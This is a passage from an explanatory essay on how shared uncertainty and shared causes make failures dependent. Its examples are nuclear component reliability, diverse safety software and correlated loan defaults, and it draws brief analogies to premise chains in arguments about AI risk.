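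To include it, analysts first identify the components whose failure rates come from the same data. The software then runs the plant model many times, each time drawing one value of q and using it for every component in the group. If it drew a separate value for each valve, the high values would rarely coincide, and the average for our pair would again be one in a million.

The guidance also warns analysts not to confuse these groups with groups of components that can fail from a shared cause, since "accounting for one type of correlation does not account for the other." The pumps of a single system might form a shared-cause group, because one cause could disable them together. A group based on shared data might include every pump of that type in the plant, because all their failure rates come from one data set. Drouin and colleagues say that a plant model should include both correlations.

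### Why the effect on a whole plant is usually small

A sevenfold error in the estimate for one pair of valves rarely causes a large error in the estimate for a whole plant. EPRI's *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), a guide from the American power industry's research institute, reports that accounting for state-of-knowledge correlation raised the estimated frequency of core damage by less than 10% in several sample models.

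One reason is that most contributions to the total don't involve two components with the same uncertain failure rate, a point *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification* (Choi, 2017) also makes. Correcting the calculation for pairs like our valves raises a plant's total calculated risk by about 6% if those pairs account for 1% of it, and more than doubles the total if they account for 20%. Data from the plant itself also help, because engineers can use them to estimate separate failure rates for valves in different systems instead of relying on one pool of records for all of them.

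The third reason is that common-cause failures often dominate the same combinations. In our example, uncertainty about q multiplies the answer by seven if β is zero, but raises it by only about 5% if β is 0.1. The belief-based effect is small in the second case because engineers have already included a much larger physical effect, so it can still be important elsewhere.

EPRI notes an exception for accidents in which several valves rupture together and reactor coolant escapes into a connected system, where the correlation can be significant. The correlation can also matter more when a regulator asks how much a proposed change would add to the risk, because the answer may depend on only a few combinations of failures. A premise chain is more like one of these combinations than like a whole plant, because its probability is a single product, not a sum in which unrelated contributions would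 dilute an error.

### Uncertainty about the dependence itself

Engineers may be unsure of β as well as q. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models*, use an example with four redundant components and 36 recorded failures, of which 35 disabled one component and one disabled two. No recorded failure disabled all four, so the estimated share that would do so depends mainly on what the analyst believed before seeing the data. Two reasonable starting beliefs give estimates of 0.1% and 2.5%. Troffaes and colleagues call this variation "somewhat alarming" and propose reporting a range of estimates that covers many starting beliefs.

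For a single pair of valves, uncertainty about β barely affects the average probability that both stick. If β is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2, that probability is still about 100 in a million. Now suppose an accident requires two such pairs to fail, in separate systems with the same unknown β and no causes in common. Squaring 100 in a million gives about one in 100 million, but averaging over the two possible values of β gives about two in 100 million. The failures of the two systems are dependent in the engineer's beliefs because the strength of the physical link within each pair is the same unknown for both.

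Pooling more records doesn't always solve this problem. Chatri and colleagues warn that plants in the international database differ in design, maintenance and regulation, and that some countries report minor impairments that others don't. Analysts therefore have to decide which records are relevant to their own plant. In two trial calculations, on diesel generators and centrifugal pumps, they had to discard some records.

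### When a mistaken belief becomes a physical link

The international database has changed engineers' view of what causes complete common-cause failures. Chatri and colleagues report that the main causes are human actions in designing or operating components rather than manufacturing defects, and that this would not have come to light without detailed records from many plants.

The countries also examined 142 events that showed signs of a poor safety culture, about 7% of the database. Staff actions and inadequate procedures contributed to about 77% of them. That percentage can't be applied to the other events, because the reviewers chose these 142 for their human failings. According to the review, one mistake can disable several backups because staff maintain all the components in a group using the same procedure, and often the same people do the work.

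Suppose a maintenance manual gives the wrong setting for a bolt, and staff who trust it overtighten the bolts on both valves. Their false belief has physically changed the valves, making both more likely to stick. A risk analyst's ignorance of q doesn't directly affect either valve. But if the analyst's estimate of q is too low and the plant uses it to schedule inspections, both valves may go too long without one and could stick as a result.

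A mistake of this kind can produce either kind of dependence, depending on whether you look at many plants or one. Suppose a tenth of all plants use the faulty manual. Valves there stick 91 times in 10,000 demands, compared with once in 10,000 elsewhere, so the average is still one in 1,000. Among plants with the same manual, the two valves at each plant fail independently. Across all plants, though, both valves stick about eight times in a million demands, rather than the one in a million you would expect if they failed independently at the average rate. An inspector with enough records could find this excess by counting. But an engineer at one plant who doesn't know whether its manual is faulty is like someone with the single bent coin. The true rate at which both valves stick at that plant is either 83 in a million or 0.01 in a million.

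Chatri and colleagues recommend assigning different people to test and maintain redundant components, and say that management systems that ensure adequate procedures may be equally important. Different people would catch a slip that one technician tends to make, but if they all follow the faulty manual, they will still overtighten the bolts on both valves.

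## Two-channel safety software: separating dependent failures from dependent beliefs

Running the same program on two computers gives no protection against a fault in the program, because both copies contain it. So engineers who want a backup for safety software sometimes ask separate teams to write their own programs from the same requirements. This is called N-version programming.

A finished program either contains a fault or doesn't, and this doesn't change with use because programs don't wear out. In principle, a program that gets an input wrong will get it wrong every time. Its failures are still unpredictable because nobody knows which inputs it will receive (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001, *Modelling software design diversity*). Software engineers therefore have to reason about both a fixed unknown, whether the program contains a fault, and a varying one, which inputs it will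 receive. This makes their work the closest engineering precedent for arguments whose premises will turn out true or false only once.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Supporters of N-version programming assumed that programs written separately would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, using students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program that uses simulated radar reflections to determine whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. They all worked from the same requirements and were told not to discuss the project with each other.

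Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million more random inputs and compared their answers with those of a 28th program, which had already passed several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed together. Programs written by students with different teachers also failed together. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one California program failed on all of those inputs too. The California program failed on fewer than one input in 1,000 overall, so if the two had failed independently, they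 would probably not have overlapped at all.

The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one student checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle at one of the points was zero, and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. In a preliminary analysis, about half of the faults involved two or more programs.

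Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one fairly small problem and might not extend to others. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than it would be if versions failed independently, not that it is useless. Because it is expensive, it has mostly been used in safety-critical systems, but The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made programs cheap enough for people to start experimenting with many versions.

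### Some inputs are harder than others

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain why separate programs fail together. Imagine everyone who might have written the program. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of these people whose program would get x wrong. If you pick two of the programs at random, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that might turn up gives

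P(both fail) = E(θ²) = E(θ)² + Var(θ)

This is the formula for two valves with the same unknown failure rate, but here the variance measures how much the difficulty actually varies from input to input, rather than an engineer's uncertainty about one fixed number. The programs fail independently, on average, only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose one input in 100 is hard. Each program fails on a hard input with probability 10% and never fails on the others, so it fails on one input in 1,000 overall. The two programs fail together on one input in 10,000, which is 100 times the one in a million expected if their failures were independent.

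In Eckhardt and Lee's example, every programmer handles 99% of inputs correctly, and one in ten gets the hardest inputs wrong. If programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would be enough to bring the probability of a wrong answer below one in a billion. Because programs tend to fail on the same hard inputs, it takes 17. Five programs still fail only about a hundredth as often as one, so redundancy helps, but far less than the independence calculation suggests. On an input that most programmers would get wrong, adding more programs makes a wrong majority more likely.

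*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to teams that use different methods and may therefore find different inputs hard. The covariance between the two teams' difficulties then replaces the variance in the formula. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* points out that if the inputs that are hard for one team are easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the pair is more reliable than it would be if the two programs failed independently.

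Hard inputs produce frequency-based dependence because each new input has its own difficulty, just as the machine with two coins picks between them again in every round. Knight and Leveson could therefore find the dependence by counting joint failures.

### A channel that might be perfect

The Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England has two protection systems, either of which can shut it down. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim convincingly that it has no faults. According to Littlewood and colleagues, its software was originally allowed to fail on no more than one in 10,000 demands, meaning occasions when the reactor needs shutting down. The regulator later accepted one in 1,000, after an analysis found that the risk would still be tolerable. The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less, and is simple enough that it might have no design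 faults.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012) analyse systems of this type in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. They call the complex system channel A and the simple one channel B. Let q be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and r the probability that B is not perfect. B is perfect if it will never fail because of a design fault.

Their argument starts from the fact that the reactor is unprotected only if both channels fail on the same demand. A perfect B never fails, so this can happen only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst about an imperfect B, which is that it fails whenever A does. The probability of system failure is therefore at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect. If you already know q and r, learning that B is imperfect tells you nothing about whether A will fail on the next demand, so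 you can multiply:

P(system fails) ≤ q × r

With q at one in 1,000 and r at one in 100, the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands.

The multiplication would not be valid for two channels that both fail occasionally, because a hard demand makes both more likely to fail. To allow for this, an assessor would need the covariance between the two channels' difficulties, which is rarely known. Perfection avoids the problem because it doesn't vary from one demand to the next. However, the calculation ignores the many failures of A that an imperfect B would in practice catch.

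Littlewood and Rushby treat B as a random draw from all the programs that the same development process might have produced, and r is the share of those that are imperfect. This lets them talk about knowing r, even though B itself either has a fault or doesn't. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, compare the sampling to drawing balls from two urns, one filled with demands and the other with programs. They admit that this is a thought experiment, and that readers may find the urn of programs harder to accept than the urn of demands. Nuclear operators can observe many demands, at least in simulation, but they will only ever have one channel B.

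An assessor who rejects the urn can instead use the chain rule and multiply their credence that B is imperfect by the probability that A fails given that B is imperfect. This is a chain of two premises, and the conditional probability matters for the same reason as in Carlsmith's argument.

### When the two probabilities are uncertain

In practice nobody knows q or r exactly. The assessor then needs the mean of their product over all the values they might have:

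E(qr) = E(q) × E(r) + Cov(q, r)

The covariance here comes only from beliefs. Littlewood and Rushby give the example of assessors who see A fail in testing and begin to wonder whether its developers understood the requirements. If B's developers worked from the same requirements, the assessors should also become less confident that B is perfect.

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that the requirements are misleading. If they are, q is 0.0055 and r is 0.055. If they are not, q is 0.0005 and r is 0.005. The means are still 0.001 and 0.01, but the mean of the product is 3.25 in 100,000, whereas the product of the means is one in 100,000. The chain rule gives the same answer. Learning that B is imperfect would raise the assessor's credence in misleading requirements from 10% to 55%, and the expected failure rate of A from 0.001 to 0.00325. Multiplying 0.00325 by the 0.01 probability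 that B is imperfect gives 3.25 in 100,000.

Littlewood and Rushby argue that the difficulty of some demands should not link the two beliefs. Testers may find that A struggles with certain demands, but this is no reason to doubt a mathematical proof that B handles every demand correctly. In their view, the only sound reason for dependent beliefs is that a higher-level fault might affect both channels, such as a fault in shared equipment or a misunderstanding of what the system has to do.

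Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues suggest a further reason. Seeing A fail might indicate that the whole problem is hard to program, which would make a flawless B less likely. Unlike the difficulty of inputs, this overall difficulty has a single value that stays the same from one demand to the next. In that respect it resembles alignment difficulty, or how hard it is to make advanced AI reliably pursue what its developers intend.

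Assessors find it very hard to put numbers on the dependence between their own beliefs. Littlewood and Rushby therefore ask them for three estimates instead. C is the probability of a fault common to both channels. Q is the mean probability that A fails if there is no such fault, and R is the mean probability that B is imperfect if there is no such fault. To be cautious, they assume that a common fault makes the whole system certain to fail. The result is

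P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × Q × R

They suggest that one in 100,000 for C, one in 1,000 for Q and one in 100 for R are plausible for a well-made system. These values give a bound of about two in 100,000, half of which comes from C.

They think the true probability of a common fault could be as low as one in ten million. They use a much higher figure because C also has to cover any other dependence between the assessor's beliefs, and because British nuclear assessors refuse to accept claims below one in 100,000 for common-cause faults. This limits how far better engineering can lower the bound. If Q and R were both one in 10,000, their product would be one in 100 million, but the bound would still be about one in 100,000.

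The method is only cautious if C is large enough. In the example with misleading requirements, the right answer was 3.25 in 100,000, above the bound of two in 100,000. The assessor would have needed to set C at 2.25 in 100,000 or more, and could not have known this without working out the dependence that C is meant to replace. Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge a related weakness in C, which combines common-cause failures with dependence between beliefs. This is a problem for very demanding applications, where engineers may have good evidence that common-cause failures are rare but still have no basis for a low C.

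Littlewood and Rushby also describe a case in which the shared fault was real. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Two computers controlled the fuel, and the one the system judged healthier could not send its commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both control computers had failed. They trace both problems to one mistaken idea about how to judge a computer's health.

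### Bounds that need no estimate of dependence

Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, take an assessor's beliefs about each channel separately and calculate the worst result that any dependence between those beliefs could produce. This avoids estimating the dependence.

Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that A fails less than once in 100,000 demands, and 95% confident that the probability of B being imperfect is below 1%. Multiplying the two claims gives one in ten million. But the assessor has a 5% doubt about each claim and hasn't said what happens if a claim is wrong. In the worst case, both claims are wrong together, and when they are, A always fails and B is certain to be imperfect. The system then has a 5% probability of being useless, so the bound on its failure probability is about 0.05, which is 500,000 times the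 product of the claims.

Claiming a lower failure probability hardly reduces the bound. If the assessor were 95% confident that A fails less than once in a billion demands, the bound would still be about 0.05. When the claimed failure probabilities are much smaller than the doubts, as they usually are, the bound is roughly the smaller of the two doubts. Channel B barely lowers the bound here, because the assessor's beliefs about A alone already imply a bound of about 0.05.

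The same beliefs also let the assessor be at least 90% confident that the system fails less than once in ten million demands, because the probability that at least one of the claims is wrong is at most 10%. This is more encouraging than the bound of 0.05 on the mean but doesn't contradict it, because the mean includes how likely the system is to fail in the remaining cases, which the 90% statement leaves out. The assessor needs the mean to judge how likely the system is to fail on the next demand.

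To lower the bound on the mean, the assessor has to rule out the worst cases. Littlewood and Povyakalo consider an assessor who is certain that A fails on at most one demand in 1,000 and that the probability that B is imperfect is at most 10%. If both doubts are justified, the system now fails at most once in 10,000 demands rather than every time. They give the resulting bound as one in 100,000, but they made an arithmetical slip, and their formula gives 5.1 in a million.

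They also try a different assumption, that the assessor's mean for each probability is no higher than the claim. From this they derive a bound of two in a million, but the derivation is wrong. An assessor could give a probability of nine in a million to the possibility that A always fails and B is certain to be imperfect. This is small enough to be consistent with everything the assessor has said, yet it makes the system's failure probability at least nine in a million. A safe bound under this assumption is one in 100,000, because the system cannot fail more often than A does on its own.

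| What the assessor adds to the two 95% claims | Bound given in 2013 | Corrected bound | Bound for a "quasi-perfect" channel B (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Certain upper limits of 1 in 1,000 for A and 10% for B | 10 in a million | 5.1 in a million | 5.2 in a million |
| Means no higher than the claims | 2 in a million | 10 in a million | 302 in a million |

Unknown dependence matters much less when the assessor can give a full probability distribution for each channel. In another of Littlewood and Povyakalo's examples, the assessor does this, and neither distribution gives much probability to very high values. The product of the two means is 2.3 in a million, and the bound is 3.75 in a million whatever the dependence. So the problem in the first example came mainly from the unexplained 5% doubts. Dependence mattered there because it allowed the worst possibilities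 for A and B to occur together.

### Programs that are nearly perfect

The last column of the table comes from Zhao and colleagues, who relaxed the requirement that B be perfect. They call a channel quasi-perfect if its failure probability is below some tiny threshold ε. For a reactor that expects about 100 demands over its lifetime, an ε of one in 10,000 gives a 99% probability of seeing no failures at all. If r is now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, the bound for known q and r becomes

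P(system fails) ≤ ε × (1 − r) + q × r

The table uses an ε of one in ten million, so the first two bounds barely change. For the last row, Zhao and colleagues use a different formula, which gives 302 in a million. That bound is valid but weaker than necessary, since A's reliability alone still guarantees a bound of ten in a million.

The main advantage of quasi-perfection is that testing can provide evidence for it. A program that fails once in a trillion demands is not perfect, but it will pass any realistic number of tests. If an assessor can't rule out that most imperfect programs fail this rarely, a long run of successes does little to show that B is perfect, though it can still show that B is good enough.

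Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with figures loosely based on Knight and Leveson's experiment, in which six of the 27 programs, or 22%, never failed. They take 22% as a cautious estimate of the share of perfect programs and set ε at one in a million. Before testing, the upper bound on the probability that B is imperfect is 78%. After ten million tests without a failure, that bound falls only to 76%, but the upper bound on the probability that B is not quasi-perfect falls from 78% to about 0.014%.

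Most of that improvement comes late in testing. After 100,000 successful tests, the second bound is still 74%, because a program that fails slightly more than once in a million demands would probably pass them all. Distinguishing such a program from a quasi-perfect one takes well over 1/ε tests. Engineers can run that many simulated demands on a simple shutdown program, but nobody can repeatedly test a premise about AI that will be settled once.

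## Loan defaults: common shocks and common uncertainty about default rates

A large bank tracks thousands of loans every year, so it can count defaults far more easily than a nuclear operator can count the failures of a shutdown program. But the bank can still badly underestimate how many borrowers will default together.

Defaults cluster partly because a recession cuts the sales of many firms at once. One firm's default can also harm another directly, which economists call contagion. *Frailty Correlated Default* (Duffie, Eckner and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of Delphi, a car-parts maker whose 2005 bankruptcy threatened the survival of General Motors. Defaults are also dependent in the beliefs of a lender who is unsure of the default rate.

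Das, Duffie and colleagues (2007) tested in *Common Failings* whether measurable conditions explain all of the clustering of defaults among US companies between 1979 and 2004. They found that the companies defaulted together more often than the measured conditions implied. The excess could come from contagion, or from a factor missing from the data that affected many companies.

### The one-factor model

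Bank regulators and rating agencies use versions of a model in which borrowers depend on each other only through the state of the economy. Heitfield (2009), in *The Past as Prologue*, sets out a simple version. Each borrower i has a score for financial health,

Yᵢ = √ρ × X + √(1 − ρ) × Uᵢ

where X is the state of the economy and Uᵢ is the borrower's own luck. Both follow a standard bell curve, and they are independent of each other. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between any two borrowers' scores. A borrower defaults if the score falls below a threshold, set so that the average probability of default is p.

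Once you know X, defaults are independent, and each borrower defaults with probability

P(default | X) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ × X) / √(1 − ρ))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. In a very large pool of similar loans, this is also the share that will default.

With p = 1% and ρ = 0.2, about 0.5% of borrowers default in a median year (X = 0). In the worst year in a hundred, the share is at least 7.5%, and in the worst in a thousand, at least 14.6%. If ρ were zero, the share would be 1% every year.

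Since the economy is in a new state each year, this is frequency-based dependence, like the illnesses of the two actors who share a restaurant. A lender with a long enough record could estimate ρ by counting. But the formula also includes p, which the lender may not know either.

### A large pool with an unknown default rate

Suppose a lender holds 10,000 equal loans. Either every loan has a 2% chance of default or every loan has a 10% chance, and the lender thinks these two possibilities are equally likely. Given the rate, the loans default independently.

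The lender should expect 6% of the loans, or 600, to default, but the chance that more than 8% default is about one half. If the rate is 10%, the expected number is 1,000 with a standard deviation of 30, so 800 or fewer defaults are almost impossible. If the rate is 2%, the expected number is 200, and more than 800 defaults are almost impossible. If the lender instead knew that the rate was 6%, 800 defaults would be more than eight standard deviations above the expected 600, and the chance of exceeding 8% would be less than one in a trillion.

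| Loans in the pool | Chance that more than 8% default, rate known to be 6% | Chance that more than 8% default, rate 2% or 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 49% |
| 10,000 | Less than one in a trillion | 50% |

Diversification usually means that a larger pool is more predictable. With N loans, the variance of the share that defaults is

E[p(1 − p)] / N + Var(p)

The first term comes from the luck of individual borrowers, and it shrinks as the pool grows. The second comes from uncertainty about the default rate. It is 0.04², or 0.0016, for a pool of any size, so the standard deviation never falls below four percentage points. The same effect linked the two valves whose failure rates came from the same data, but here 10,000 loans share the same uncertain default rate.

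As with the bent coin and the machine, the figures for a single year are the same whether the default rate is fixed but unknown or picked afresh each year. Over twenty years, more than 8% of loans would default in about ten of the yearly pools if the rate were picked afresh each year, but in either all twenty or none if it were fixed.

### Slices of a pool

A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) divides a pool of loans or bonds into slices, called tranches, which investors can buy. The tranches take losses in order. The junior tranche absorbs the first losses, and a senior tranche loses money only after losses have wiped out everything below it.

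Suppose the lender recovers nothing from borrowers who default, and the junior tranche of the 10,000-loan pool absorbs losses up to 8%. If the default rate is known to be 6%, the senior tranche is almost perfectly safe. If the rate is equally likely to be 2% or 10%, the senior tranche has a 50% chance of losing money. The average loan has a 6% chance of default in both cases.

Heitfield shows that a similar problem arises with ordinary economic shocks. One of his examples is a senior tranche of a very large pool of loans, each of which has a 10% probability of default and loses 45% of its value if it defaults. The tranche takes losses only when the pool has lost more than 18%, so its default probability is 0.92%. In the worst 2% of economic conditions, that rises to 46%. A single loan with nearly the same overall default probability, 0.90%, defaults only 8% of the time in those conditions.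 This is because its default depends more on its borrower's own luck, whereas pooling removes that luck from the tranche and leaves the shared risk.

Rating agencies graded both kinds of security on the same scale, with AAA at the top, mainly by how likely they were to default or how much they were expected to lose. Neither measure shows how likely a security is to fail at the same time as others.

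### Frailty in US corporate defaults

Duffie and colleagues looked for a shared influence on defaults that nobody had measured. Their data covered 2,793 US public companies outside finance from 1979 to 2004, of which 496 defaulted. They predicted each company's default rate from its debts relative to its assets, its recent share returns, short-term interest rates and the returns of the stock market as a whole. They then multiplied every company's rate by the same unobserved amount:

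default rate = (rate predicted from the measured data) × exp(Y)

Statisticians call an unobserved influence of this kind frailty. Y drifts over time, so the researchers had to infer its path from periods when more or fewer companies defaulted than expected from the measured data. They estimated that frailty made defaults about three times as likely in 2001 as in 1995.

An analyst using this model cannot observe Y's current level and does not know how it will change. Duffie and colleagues separated these two sources of uncertainty using the 1,813 companies in their data that were active in January 1998. They calculated how many would default over the next five years under three assumptions, keeping each company's default probability the same under all three.

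| What the companies share | 95th percentile of defaults | 99th percentile of defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the current level of frailty nor its future changes | 144 | 150 |
| The current level only | 180 | 204 |
| The current level and future changes | 216 | 265 |

In fact 195 companies defaulted. That is well beyond the 99th percentile in the first row, but only around the 91st in the last.

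Sharing an uncertain current level raises the 99th percentile by 54 defaults, and sharing future changes raises it by another 61. The first increase is belief-based, since it would disappear if the analyst knew the level of Y in January 1998. The second would remain, because new shocks would still hit all the companies together. This is therefore a measured case from finance in which the two kinds of dependence are about equally important. The measurement relies on the model, whose parameters the researchers estimated using data from the same five years, so the 91st percentile was not a forecast that anyone made in 1998.

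Year-by-year results also favour including frailty. When the model left it out, the number of defaults in 1994 was below the 1st percentile of the predicted distribution, and the numbers in 1990 and 2001 were above the 99.9th. Once frailty was included, the actual numbers were spread fairly evenly over the predicted distributions. Yet it made almost no difference to how well the model identified which companies would default, so an analyst who checked only the predictions for individual companies would have had little reason to include it.

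Whether a risk factor counts as frailty depends on whether the analyst has measured it. The collapses of Enron and WorldCom suggested that other companies might also be hiding bad accounts. If analysts had a reliable measure of accounting quality, they could add it to the measured data, and accounting quality would no longer be part of Y. Duffie and colleagues recommend adding such measures whenever possible, but they expect analysts always to miss some factors, so they also allow for an unknown one.

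### When one default is evidence about others

The lender described earlier thinks the default rate is either 2% or 10%. If the first loan to come due defaults, the lender's credence in the higher rate should rise from 50% to 83%. The lender's probability of default for each other loan then rises from 6% to 8.7%, by the same reasoning as for the bent coin.

The increase equals the covariance between the two loans' default probabilities divided by the probability of the default that occurred, or 0.0016 / 0.06. *Is Credit Event Risk Priced?* (Collin-Dufresne, Goldstein and Helwege, 2010) derives the same rule for a whole bond market. In its model, investors don't know which of several states the economy is in, and each state has its own default rates. An unexpected default raises the probability they assign to the states in which defaults are common, and time without a default slowly lowers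 it.

Besides Enron, they cite the takeover of the food and tobacco company RJR Nabisco, which the buyers financed mostly with debt. The takeover made RJR's existing bonds much riskier. Investors also learned from it that even a very large company could be the target of such a deal, so the bonds of other large companies looked riskier too.

To test whether bond markets react in this way, Collin-Dufresne and colleagues examined month-end prices of relatively safe US corporate bonds from 1973 to 1998. They found 158 bonds whose yields had jumped by at least two percentage points in a month relative to government bond yields. They then searched the financial press for an explanation, such as a large loss or a takeover, and found one for 112 bonds issued by 40 firms. After they dropped repeat shocks to the same bonds, 25 months contained a new event and 273 did not.

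In the months with an event, investors came to see corporate bonds in general as riskier and moved to safety, which raised the value of government bonds. The reaction was stronger when the firm was large. The researchers say this could be because investors were learning about the economy or because the event directly harmed the firm's suppliers and lenders. Some of the events fell in recessions, when other bad news was arriving. The researchers controlled for several such influences, but 25 months is a small sample.

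An investor with a thousand bonds can easily absorb one default, but not contagion, a loss of confidence in all thousand. Collin-Dufresne and colleagues calculated how much extra return investors should demand for each risk. They attributed a premium of 1.25 percentage points a year on medium-grade bonds entirely to these two risks, with at most 0.06 points for a sudden default by the bond's own issuer and the rest for contagion. *On Bounding Credit Event Risk Premia* (Bai, Collin-Dufresne and colleagues, 2012) later found further evidence that the premium for an issuer's own default is tiny. *Modeling Credit Contagion via the Updating of Fragile Beliefs* applies a related model to European governments, in which contagion accounts for most of the variation in the price of insurance against default.

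These premiums don't measure how much more often firms actually default together. In the 2010 model, investors who distrust their own estimates give extra weight to bad states when they price bonds, so prices can react strongly to a default even if the probabilities of other defaults have barely changed.

### Many loans, few years

A lender who is unsure of p can collect more data. In *Measuring Portfolio Credit Risk Correctly*, Tarashev (2009) asked how much uncertainty would remain with a realistic amount of data. In his example, a lender has ten years of records on 200 borrowers, which give an estimated default rate of 1% and an estimated correlation of 0.2. Every default is assumed to be a total loss, and the lender wants to know the loss that the portfolio will exceed only once in a thousand years.

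Treating the estimates of the default rate and the correlation as exact gives 14.6 cents per dollar lent, as in the earlier example. Allowing for errors in both gives 18.5 cents, which is 27% higher. Uncertainty about the default rate alone adds 3.2 cents, and uncertainty about the correlation alone adds 0.4. The default rate is more uncertain partly because the lender in this example observes it only once a year, but can estimate the correlation from monthly changes in the value of each borrower's assets.

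When only the default rate is uncertain, there is an exact formula for the loss:

loss = Φ((m + √(ρ + σ²) × 3.09) / √(1 − ρ))

Here m is the lender's best estimate of Φ⁻¹(p), and σ² is the variance of the lender's uncertainty about it. The 3.09 corresponds to the worst year in a thousand. Setting σ² to zero gives the one-factor formula again. In a forecast for one year, uncertainty about the default rate has the same effect as a stronger link to the economy. But as with the valves, more data would reduce σ² without changing ρ.

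The number of years of data matters more than the number of borrowers. With five years of records instead of ten, the addition for uncertainty about both numbers more than doubles, from 3.9 to 8.2 cents. With 50 borrowers instead of 200, it rises only to 5.9 cents. All borrowers in the same year experience the same economy, so adding borrowers averages out their individual luck but provides no more examples of good and bad years. Tarashev regards his results as a lower bound because he assumed identical borrowers and the best possible estimates, neither of which real lenders have.

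Having few years of data is a bigger problem for senior tranches. Heitfield simulated an analyst who sees the default rate of a practically unlimited number of loans each year and knows the correlation and the loss on each default. The only unknown is the loans' long-run default rate, whose true value is 10%. The table shows the range of the middle 90% of the analyst's estimates.

| Years of data | Default rate of the pooled loans (true value 10%) | Default probability of the senior tranche (true value 0.92%) | Default probability of a single loan (true value 0.92%) |
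|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0% to 16.6% | 0.03% to 3.50% | 0.31% to 1.92% |
| 10 | 6.3% to 14.5% | 0.12% to 2.66% | 0.44% to 1.59% |
| 30 | 7.8% to 12.5% | 0.34% to 1.81% | 0.62% to 1.28% |

After five years of data, the highest estimate in the range is about three times the lowest for the pooled loans and more than a hundred times the lowest for the senior tranche. The analyst needs about 30 years of data to rate the tranche as precisely as five years would allow for a single loan with the same probability of default.

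Errors in the correlation matter too. Heitfield (2008), in *Parameter Uncertainty and the Credit Risk of Collateralized Debt Obligations*, considers a senior tranche of a pool of 100 medium-grade bonds. An analyst who assumes a correlation of 0.15 when it is actually 0.20 would understate the tranche's risk by more than half. The bonds' average risk does not depend on the correlation, so checking them one by one would not reveal the mistake.

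### How small errors compound

Banks also built new securities from the tranches of existing ones. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2008), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, simulated the effect of small errors on such a security. They began with 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years and would lose half its value if it did. The correlation within a pool was 0.2, and bonds in different pools defaulted independently.

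They divided each pool into a junior tranche that absorbed losses up to 6%, a middle tranche for losses from 6% to 12%, and a senior tranche for the rest. The middle tranches were rated BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating. They then combined all 40 middle tranches into a new pool and divided it at the same points. The new middle tranche received the highest rating, AAA. It was made entirely from tranches rated nine grades lower, but it would lose money only if many of them failed together.

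If the bonds' true default probability is 7.5% instead of 5%, the bonds themselves deserve a rating only two grades lower, but the new middle tranche drops from AAA to BBB−. At 10%, the new middle tranche loses half of its expected payoff and falls below the lowest rating, while the original senior tranches lose only 0.01% of theirs.

The new tranche is so fragile because one estimate applies to all 4,000 bonds. The simulation keeps the pools independent, but if the 5% estimate is too low, it is too low in every pool, and all 40 middle tranches are riskier than the analyst thinks. Combining them doesn't protect against that error. Coval and colleagues recommend including uncertainty about default probabilities in the calculation, which would leave far fewer securities with AAA ratings.

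*A Little Knowledge Is A Dangerous Thing* (Luo, Tang and Wang, 2009) applied a related correction, the frailty model, to 279 actual CDOs issued between 1997 and 2004, and found that it would have reduced the amount rated AAA by 12% on average. Among CDOs built from other asset-backed securities, which include most mortgage-based CDOs, agencies had by December 2008 downgraded about 80% of the AAA tranches that the model classified as high-risk and none of those it classified as low-risk. The difference is impressive, but the downgrades came in a single financial crisis, so they are closer to one test of the model than to dozens of independent ones.

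### One belief about house prices

Many of the securities that failed in that crisis depended on American mortgages. When house prices fall, more borrowers owe more than their homes are worth, and defaults rise across the country. According to Heitfield, by February 2009 Standard & Poor's had downgraded 27% by value of the US mortgage securities from 2005 to 2007 that it had originally rated AAA.

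Coval and colleagues reproduce an account of a telephone call in March 2007 between another agency, Fitch, and an investment firm, First Pacific Advisors. The account comes from the investment firm's chief executive. Fitch's staff reportedly said that their model depended on borrowers' credit scores and on house prices continuing to rise by a few percent a year, as they had for 50 years. If prices stayed flat for a long time, the model would start to break down. If they fell by 1% or 2% a year, it would break down completely, and losses might reach securities rated AA or AAA.

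The securities contained many separate mortgages, but this assumption about national prices applied to all of them. More mortgage records from years of rising prices would have provided little evidence of how likely a national fall was.

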